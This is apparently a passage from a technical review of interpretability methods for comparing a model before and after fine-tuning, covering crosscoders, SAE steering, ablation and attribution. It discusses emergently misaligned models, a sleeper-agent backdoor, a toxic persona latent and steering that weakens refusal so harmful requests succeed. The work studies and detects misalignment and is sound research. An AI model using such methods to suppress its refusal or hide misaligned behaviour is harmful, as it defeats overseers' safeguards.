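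The other error is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one old concept into two latents that each appear specific to one model. Suppose both models represent a concept equally, and one shared latent fires at 5 with a direction of length 1 for each model. The penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. Two separate latents that each fire at 5, one with a direction of length 1 only for the original model and the other with the same only for the fine-tuned model, give the same reconstruction and a penalty of 5 + 5 = 10. The loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder may learn the two separate latents.

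### Latent scaling

The paper detects both errors with *latent scaling*, which checks whether a supposedly new latent also helps to explain the original model's activations. It takes the latent's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple that fits each model's activations best, by least squares:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - h^{m}(x_i) \right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{orig}}}{\beta_j^{\text{ft}}}$$

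Here $m$ is either model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula that is quick to compute:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{m}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means that the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Suppose a latent is either off or has an activation of 1, its direction has length 1, and its concept has strength 5 when present. If the concept is present in 95% of the latent's firings in the fine-tuned model and 10% in the original, then $\beta$ is 4.75 for the fine-tuned model and 0.5 for the original, and the ratio is about 0.11.

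To distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling, the team repeats the fit on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its reconstruction errors. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept appears in the original model's reconstruction error, whereas after latent decoupling it appears in the reconstruction because other latents supply it.

The remedy is to change how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed average number per input. It does not penalise the length of a direction, which removes the pressure that shrinks weak directions to zero. It also favours the shared latent in the decoupling example, because that latent takes up one of the limited places instead of the two that separate latents would need.

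The team trained both types of crosscoder on several pairs of models and counted a latent as falsely specific if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Original and fine-tuned model | Marked as specific with L1 | False | Marked as specific with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
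| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the latents that the L1 crosscoder marked as new in Gemma's chat tuning were false positives, as were more than 95% of those it marked in the medical and reasoning models. An analyst who described the marked latents and counted them by subject would mostly have described artefacts.

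BatchTopK's 134 latents for Gemma are much more trustworthy, and the team found many of them easy to interpret. But this crosscoder still doesn't capture everything that changed. When the team used all its latents to make the base model's activations approximate the chat model's, the gap between the two models' predictions shrank by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the first few words. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did.

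The team also says it cannot tell whether chat tuning created a latent or changed where an existing one fires. This matters because several of its chat-specific latents are for refusal, yet Galichin and colleagues reproduced the refusal direction's effects in the same model with latents from a base-model SAE. Both findings can be true because a crosscoder compares the two models on the same tokens, so a direction that the base model uses only in other contexts can count as specific to the chat model.

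The L1 crosscoder provides some evidence that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them at different times. It had 109 pairs of latents with nearly identical directions, and in each pair, one latent seemed specific to each model. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts.

### Learning the difference directly

The zeros in the table could mean that medical and reasoning training created no new latents, or that the BatchTopK crosscoder missed them because it is biased toward shared latents. In the team's example, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over a model-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. Narrow fine-tuning usually causes small changes, so latents that represent them may not be selected.

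One alternative is a difference SAE, which researchers train on the vector $h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{orig}}(x)$. The subtraction removes whatever the two activations share, so the dictionary uses all its latents for what changed. Galichin and colleagues cite work in which such SAEs isolated latents for refusal. However, an active latent doesn't show whether fine-tuning strengthened one thing or weakened its opposite, because both can produce the same vector. The decoder's offset can also absorb a change that is the same at every token, leaving no latent for it, so it helps to examine the average difference separately.

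Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that describe differences and add a term to the training loss that only those latents can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{orig}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2$$

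Here $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the reserved latents, the zero removes the shared ones, and the matrices $W$ contain the two models' decoder directions. Most of the training text came from web pages and ordinary chats, plus the fine-tuning data when available. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference in the two settings where the team tried it. The team also generated answers to 200,000 general prompts, half with each model, and ran both models on all of them. These answers include the kind of text the fine-tuned model has learned to write, and each comparison still uses the same words for both models.

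The team tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and compared it with other crosscoders. One of these, DSF, also designates some latents as shared, and another is an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with a sparsity budget of 400. The table shows how many models each method succeeded on.

| Fine-tuned models | Total | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B with emergent misalignment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
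| Llama 3.1 8B with emergent misalignment | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama models with a false belief about cakes or a Kansas vote | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, guessing game with the secret word "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, preference for cats learned from numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With a budget of 200, the BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, since the paper gives both figures.

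A method succeeded if it found a latent whose steering effect and top-activating examples both fit the fine-tuning. For the Delta-Crosscoder, the team examined the three difference latents with the most unequal decoder lengths in each model. In the misaligned models, steering one latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers, and steering another controlled refusal.

The perfect score depends on a generous reading of some cases. Steering the cat model on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects, and steering the original Qwen towards the latent made it talk more about animals in general. In the guessing game, steering produced riddles and caution but not the secret word, which the researchers found in the top-activating examples. They also knew what each model had learned when they judged the fit. The advantage over the other crosscoders seems real, particularly for Llama,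 but the evidence is stronger for some of the ten successes than for others.

The paper says DSF had 40% "false positives", but these are the four models for which DSF found no suitable latent. Most readers would call them misses. A false positive rate would show how often a method presents a latent as important when it isn't.

### How many latents rise by luck

Examining three latents leaves much less room for chance than searching a whole SAE. Suppose an SAE has 2 million latents, about as many as the one for GPT-4o, and fine-tuning changed none of them. Each measured activation difference still varies a little with the choice of prompts. If this noise is normal and independent across latents, the probability that a given latent exceeds four standard errors is about 0.0000317, so the expected number that do is

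$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0000317 \approx 63$$

If 5,000 latents pass the cut-off, 63 false rises would be a small share of them, but if only 80 pass, false rises could be the majority. Raising the cut-off to 5.5 standard errors would reduce the expected number of false rises to about 0.04, but it would also miss some real changes.

Real latents' activations are neither normally distributed nor independent. Most latents are inactive on most text, so a single prompt can determine the average. Suppose a latent rises by 22 on one of 44 prompts and doesn't change on the others. Its activation difference is 0.5, which could place it high in a ranking, but the standard error is also 0.5. The standard error should be calculated from the variation between prompts, since neighbouring tokens in one answer are too similar to count as separate measurements.

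Latents with similar directions also tend to rise together. If the chosen prompts happen to favour sarcasm, several sarcasm latents may move up the list at once. That one accident may explain all of their rises, so they may not be independent evidence of a theme.

The easiest remedy is to select latents on one set of prompts and measure them again on a fresh set. Of 63 latents that passed by chance, only one or two should exceed even two standard errors the second time. The second measurement also estimates the size of a real rise more fairly, because selecting the largest values favours latents whose first measurement was too high.

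More prompts cannot show whether another training run would have raised the same latent. Fine-tuning has random elements, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called the seed. If $\sigma_s$ is the variation between seeds and $\sigma_p$ the variation between prompts, then with $S$ training runs measured on the same $N$ prompts, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{N}}$$

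Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between runs ($\sigma_s$) and 0.66 between prompts ($\sigma_p$). With one run and 44 prompts, the standard error is 0.14. Using 4,400 prompts reduces it only to 0.10, but using five runs as well reduces it to 0.05. Wang and colleagues average over nine misaligned models, which also reduces the noise between runs somewhat, although those models differ in their training data too.

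A null comparison tests the whole procedure by applying it to two models that shouldn't differ in any important way. Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each difference latent, the original model's share of the total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and no latent passed the steering test. This is reassuring, but it is the easiest possible null, because identical models have identical activations on the same text and so gave the crosscoder no difference to misinterpret.

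A harder test would be to fine-tune two copies of the model on the same harmless data with different seeds. Their activations would differ in many small ways that have nothing to do with a new behaviour. Running the full procedure on this pair, including the descriptions and the steering, would show how often it produces a plausible explanation when there is no new behaviour to explain. Bricken and colleagues' model without a backdoor served a similar purpose for stage-wise diffing, and it yielded a surprising number of latents that seemed relevant.

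### Neurons as a fixed dictionary

The dictionary an SAE learns depends on its random seed, and Shi and colleagues list this instability among the documented failures of SAEs. A finding is therefore more credible if a second SAE, trained with a different seed, also has a rising latent with a similar direction.

A model's own neurons avoid this problem because they don't require training a separate dictionary. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace which parts of a model cause its outputs. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates from a preliminary audit that nearly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind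 thinks several of Cammarata's examples still mix meanings.

If neurons are as interpretable as Cammarata suggests, they are a sensible second dictionary for comparing models. Neuron 17 in a layer of the original model corresponds to neuron 17 in the same layer of the fine-tuned model, and no sparsity penalty makes it look specific to either. Its role may still have changed, because fine-tuning can alter the weights that determine when it fires and what it adds to the residual stream. Some neurons would also appear to rise by chance. Under the same assumptions as before, even the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI described in GPT-2 would produce about ten false rises at four standard errors.

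## How is it tested whether a latent drives the behaviour?

A latent that rises in every training run may track the misbehaviour without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, researchers change the latent while the model runs and check whether the behaviour changes too.

### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering adds the same multiple of the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, here scaled to length one, at every token, whatever the latent was doing there. A negative strength subtracts the direction. Clamping instead fixes the latent's activation at a chosen value $c$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation, set the latent to $c$, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The decoder is linear, so the other latents cancel out:

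$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Both common kinds of ablation are special cases. Zero ablation sets $c = 0$, and mean ablation sets $c$ to the latent's average $\mu_i$ over some reference text:

$$x \leftarrow x - f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \leftarrow x + \big(\mu_i - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 6 on one token and 0 on the next, and its average is 0.5. Zero ablation subtracts 6 from the first token and doesn't change the second. Mean ablation subtracts 5.5 from the first and adds 0.5 to the second. Steering with a coefficient of −4 subtracts 4 from both, which pushes the second token in a direction the latent never produces, since its activation cannot be negative. Negative steering can therefore suppress a behaviour that the latent wasn't causing, so ablation is better evidence that a model relies on a latent.

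When studying the effect of fine-tuning, a sensible value for $\mu_i$ is the latent's average activation in the original model. Zero ablation also removes whatever the latent did before fine-tuning, so it can show that the behaviour depends on the latent, but not that it depends on the increase in activation.

Intervening on a latent can also discard the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass the altered reconstruction to the next layer without adding the error back. The model then loses that part even if the latent hasn't changed, so a fair baseline for this method is the same model running on the unaltered reconstruction.

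### How strong the intervention is

Researchers measure steering strength in different units. Wang and colleagues use the typical length of GPT-4o's activations on ordinary instructions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses multiples of the latent's own maximum activation. Suppose activations typically have length 100 and the latent never exceeds 10. A strength of 0.4 in the first unit then adds a vector of length 40, four times the latent's maximum. Reporting the strength in both units therefore helps.

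Strong steering also makes a model worse at everything else. In AxBench, a judging model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the target concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. Stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score for every method whose strength Wu and colleagues varied.

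Counting only misaligned answers can hide this damage. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 60 misaligned answers out of 100. After negative steering it gives only 10, but another 80 are gibberish. Half of the 20 readable answers are still misaligned, so most of the apparent improvement comes from answers becoming gibberish. A limit on incoherent answers, such as the 10% that OpenAI's team used, prevents the worst cases, and reporting their rate lets readers judge how much damage remains.

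### Four claims and their tests

Saying that a latent "drives" a behaviour can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The latent can produce the behaviour | Raise it in the original model |
| The fine-tuned model relies on the latent | Lower it in the fine-tuned model |
| The effect is specific to this latent and this behaviour | Repeat both tests with random latents, and measure other behaviours |
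| The latent's natural level predicts the behaviour | Compare the level with the behaviour, without intervening |

Kassem and colleagues steer both the original and the fine-tuned model in both directions, because if steering with a latent works in the original model, the capability was there before fine-tuning. For GPT-4o's toxic persona latent, there is evidence for the first, second and fourth claims. The third is also supported, because the toxic persona latent raised misalignment to 57%, while the weakest of the ten latents selected from the 1,000 tested raised it to only 6%.

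The following example uses invented rates of misbehaviour:

| | Before | After changing the latent | After changing random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising, in the original model | 0% | 40% | 5% |
| Lowering, in the fine-tuned model | 60% | 10% | 50% |

The specific effect is the change caused by the latent minus the change caused by random latents. It is 40 − 5 = 35 points for raising the latent and 50 − 10 = 40 points for lowering it. Both tests succeed, so the latent can produce the behaviour and the fine-tuned model seems to depend on it.

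Suppose only the first test had succeeded, and lowering the latent had left misbehaviour at 50%, as lowering random latents did. The latent would be able to produce the behaviour, but the fine-tuned model might produce it in a different way. Similarly, a prompt asking for villainous answers can make a model misbehave, but that doesn't explain what the training did.

If only the second test had succeeded, and raising the latent had given just 5%, the latent would be necessary for the behaviour in the fine-tuned model but not sufficient to produce it. It might act together with other latents that also rose, or it might have a more general role, such as enabling the model to give direct advice, good or bad. Checking whether ablation also reduces good advice would help to distinguish these possibilities.

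Researchers usually test the fourth claim across models, by checking whether the latent is more active in the misaligned ones. A harder test within one model is to record the latent's activation at the last token of each prompt and check whether it is higher before misaligned answers than before harmless ones. This avoids artificial strengths, but it only shows a correlation. It can also miss a latent that rose by the same amount on every prompt, because a uniform increase doesn't help predict which answers will be misaligned.

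### What to use as a control

A random direction can change a model's behaviour too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the direction under study had a much larger effect, shifting the outcome by 23.7 points one way and 17.8 the other, relative to the random direction. The paper calls a single random direction a limited control because another one might behave differently. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random directions, each scaled to the length of the steering vector, and subtracts their effects. Its main results barely depended on which of the five it used.

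Random vectors may also be too weak a comparison. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered a Llama model against one SAE latent and against three together, with damage rates of 12.5% and 20.8% on control tasks. Random directions of the same length caused no damage. A random vector probably points mostly in directions that later layers ignore, while a decoder direction resembles something the model uses. Random latents from the same SAE are therefore a better comparison, and latents that also rose after fine-tuning are better still. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* chose its random latents from those that had risen.

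Most latents are inactive on most text, and ablating an inactive latent (setting it to zero) does nothing. The control latents in an ablation test should therefore be about as active as the latent being tested.

The number of random latents used as controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. If a latent has no special effect, the chance that it beats all 20 random latents is 1 in 21, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the researcher chose the latent before seeing its effect. If it was the best of 1,000 in a steering test, it should be compared with the best of 1,000 random latents or tested again on new prompts. The researcher should also search for the best steering strength in the same way for the random latents.

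### When a successful test misleads

Steering can push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared normal activations with those produced by three common intervention methods, including SAE reconstruction. All three moved activations away from the normal distribution. They also point out that some experiments multiply a latent's value by up to 15. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text, steering can produce the expected behaviour without showing that the latent normally causes it.

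Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. The usual distance measures, which flag unusual activations, did not identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing.

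A better method was to keep later neurons' activations within their ranges in normal runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of activations was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of a hidden pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of learned intervention on a grammar task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that intervention away from the direction that normally carries the answer. The problem therefore looks rare in ordinary use, although the check would miss many cases of the harder kind.

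A simpler safeguard is to test the latent at its natural strength. The researcher runs both models on the same text and gives the latent in the original model the value it has in the fine-tuned one:

$$x^{\text{orig}} \;\leftarrow\; x^{\text{orig}} + \big(f_i(x^{\text{ft}}) - f_i(x^{\text{orig}})\big)\, d_i$$

If fine-tuning raised the latent's activation by 1 but the behaviour appears only when steering adds 40, the latent can produce the behaviour, but the rise alone probably doesn't explain why the behaviour changed.

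Steering along $d_i$ may also change the behaviour by activating a different latent. Steering by a length $L$ along $d_i$ changes latent $j$'s value before the threshold by $L\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$, where $e_j$ is that latent's encoder direction. If $e_j$ has length one and its cosine similarity with $d_i$ is 0.5, a steering vector of length 40 raises latent $j$'s value by 20. A latent for mild sarcasm could then appear to cause malice because steering with it activates a neighbouring latent for cruelty. Holding the neighbour at its usual value during steering would test whether it is responsible. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the closeness of a latent's neighbours partly predicts how much steering it needs for a given effect, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546.

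Damage to a model's refusal can look like a change in its values. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and that such effects correlate with how much a steering vector overlaps with the model's refusal direction. The steering had only weakened refusal, but a researcher who measured only harmful answers might conclude that it had made the model malicious.

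The grader can also make mistakes. A latent for a villain's tone could raise a malice score without making the advice any worse. For Llama and Qwen, Arditi and Chen used multiple-choice questions, where tone doesn't affect the score. In the other direction, Jørgensen and Hansen found several steered answers that matched the target concept but that the judging model had scored zero for it.

### The subspace illusion

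A related dispute concerns activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy part of an activation from one run into the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying only the part along a direction $v$ can change the answer even when the model does not store the relevant information there.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

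$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

When the network runs normally, only the third unit determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ does not involve the third unit. Suppose the network is processing $x = 1$ and a researcher replaces the hidden units' component along $v$ with its value from a run with $x = 5$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch used the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which never happens in a normal run.

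Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which two named people go to a shop and one of them gives something to the other, whose name is the right answer. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to change the answer, and patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer's activation did not reduce it (−8%). When they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7% before the same removal and 127.5% after it. They conclude that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for the many SAEs trained there.

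Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the check can also reject a genuine direction. In the small network, they remove the ignored part from the direction of the third unit and calculate that only 20% of its effect remains, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the remaining vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as in the original definition of a patch, restores the full output of 5. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, because the small network has only one output. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the check works in larger models.

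Their other, stronger objection is that the patch in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov's team had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components usually contribute to one answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. If the change in an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole change. Suppose copying the whole activation shifts the output by 2. One part can shift it by 3 if the rest shifts it back by 1. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to select such a part. In one example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying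 the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole state.

SAE latents aren't trained to affect behaviour, so a latent picked in advance is less prone to this problem. But steering with 1,000 latents and keeping the strongest does mildly select for an effect on behaviour. A useful comparison would be to copy the fine-tuned model's entire activation into the original model at the same layer. If that produces misbehaviour 30% of the time and steering with one latent produces it 57% of the time, the extra 27 percentage points are not evidence about what fine-tuning did.

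### When a failed test misleads

Removing a latent may not change the behaviour, even if the latent normally drives it, because another part of the model can take over. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on this backup behaviour, in which later parts of a model that are normally inactive become active when researchers remove an earlier one.

The behaviour may also depend on many latents at once. If five latents each contribute 1 to a total, and the model misbehaves whenever the total is above 3, removing any one leaves 4, so the misbehaviour continues and each latent seems irrelevant. Removing two lowers the total to 3, and the misbehaviour stops. Likewise, in Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent, zeroing one latent didn't stop the backdoor, but zeroing a group with similar directions did. After a failed test, it is worth ablating the leading latents together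 and comparing the result with that of ablating equally large groups of other active latents.

A latent can also fail the test because the steering was too weak. Khan and colleagues found that latents in late layers often needed stronger steering than their experiments allowed. A first round at one fixed strength, such as OpenAI's, could miss these latents.

### How reliably SAE latents steer

Failed tests are common enough that researchers have asked whether SAE latents are good for steering at all. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they generated answers to ten instructions at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. These are the average scores, where 2 is the maximum:

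| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Even a simple difference of averages beat the SAE latents. Choosing the latent that best detected the concept didn't help, so evidently a latent can detect a concept well without producing it well. But steering towards the described concept will also fail if the latent's description is wrong, even if the latent has a strong effect of another kind. Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions account for part of the poor result.

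Arad and colleagues tried to choose better latents by measuring their effect on the output. They take the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates with a latent, amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and its probability is $p$, the output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \;\;\text{(steered)} \;-\; \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \;\;\text{(unsteered)}$$

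One latent fires on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it did nothing at first, then made the model repeat "school". Another latent, with an output score of 0.81, promotes the word "hair", and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the promoted tokens, while random subsets of the same size made no significant difference.

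On AxBench, the team reports an improvement of two to three times. The filter explains only some of it:

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |

At layer 31, most of the improvement came before filtering, presumably from other differences in how the team steered. The filter added only 0.083 there, compared with 0.253 at layer 20. The filtered scores also probably cover fewer concepts than the other scores, because removing a latent removes its concept from the test.

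Later work suggests that the descriptions matter more than the filter. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate strength for each latent. Their steering scores were close to LoRA's in AxBench but still below prompting, and using the output score improved them only modestly. Good labels based on activity alone were often enough to find latents with the expected effect. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents with the highest activation statistics did not give the best steering.

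A model scores higher on AxBench when it mentions a concept, but a latent behind misaligned behaviour may have a less visible effect. The output score has a similar bias because it depends on particular words. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 tend to score low on it, and GPT-4o's toxic persona latent comes from a middle layer. A filter based on promoted words could easily reject a latent that changes what kind of character the model plays, so measuring the behaviour itself makes more sense for such latents.

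## Are the latents that rise most the ones that matter most?

Steering tests are slow. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, testing one latent at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes in the smaller models. At an hour each, testing all 131,000 latents of one SAE one at a time would take about 15 years, so researchers steer only with latents near the top of some ranking. Most studies rank latents by how much they rose, so researchers may never test a latent that matters but rose only a little.

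### Large rises with little effect

For small changes, a latent's effect on the output is roughly its rise in activation multiplied by how much the output changes per unit of activation. The activation difference measures only the rise. A latent that rises a lot can therefore change the output much less than one that rises slightly, if later layers respond much more weakly to its direction.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which two components of an activation are equal on every prompt, but the output depends only on the second. Both components track the output perfectly, yet steering the first doesn't change it. More generally, they prove that data on activations and outputs cannot determine the size of an intervention's effect, or even its sign, when the intervention moves activations in a direction the data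 don't cover.

They also give a real example, with Gemma 2 9B completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first on an activation-based statistic barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much as the first ablation did. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

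For emergent misalignment, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports no correlation between a latent's rank by rise and how well it steers. These are five of the latents that made Gemma 2 9B control models misaligned:

| Latent | Rank by rise (medical, legal, security) | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic praise | 4, 4, 5 | 10% |
| Deception and entrapment | 13, 31, 369 | 7% |
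| Rhetoric of collective mobilisation | 20, 45, 158 | 31% |
| Prescriptive morality about gender | 130, 32, 166 | 35% |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 74, 174, 330 | 36% |

An analyst who tested only the ten largest rises in each domain would have found the sarcasm latent but missed three that steer much better. Still, all five latents were in the top 200 of 131,000 in at least one domain. Across the study's models and layers, only 7% to 27% of latents changed at all, and a latent that didn't change can hardly explain a change in behaviour. The size of the rise therefore seems to be a reasonable way to shortlist latents for testing, but a poor way to rank those on the shortlist.

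Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) reached a similar result with a different test in *BLOCK-EM*. While fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice, they penalised the model whenever any of 20 chosen latents moved in the direction associated with misalignment. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it somewhat, and penalising 20 that had passed steering tests worked much better.

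Ranking by average rise can also miss latents that fire rarely, because their averages stay small. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) examined four types of SAE and found that in three of them, latents that fired on fewer tokens were more likely to have a causal effect, with rank correlations between firing frequency and causal effect of −0.10 to −0.70. In the fourth type, TopK, the correlation was +0.74, meaning that latents that fired more often were more likely to have an effect. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o is a TopK SAE, so missing rare latents may be less of a concern there than in other SAEs.

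### Attribution

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025) ranks each latent by an estimate of how much less probable a particular answer would become if that latent were at its usual level. The estimate depends on both the latent's activation and the answer's sensitivity to it.

Let $L$ be the model's loss on the answer, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over a large and varied set of prompts, and $d_i$ the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one. Mean ablation replaces the part of $a_t$ that lies along $d_i$ with the average value:

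$$a_t' = a_t - \big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)\, d_i$$

If this raises the loss, the latent was making the answer more probable. Measuring the change exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, which is too expensive for a dictionary of 2 million. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss near $a_t$ by a straight line, whose slope is the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{a_t} L$:

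$$L(a_t') - L(a_t) \;\approx\; g_t \cdot (a_t' - a_t)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the attribution:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every token, after which scoring a latent takes only a few multiplications. These invented numbers show how the score works for three latents:

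| Latent | Gradient along $d_i$ | Distance above average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Y | −0.02 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Z | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

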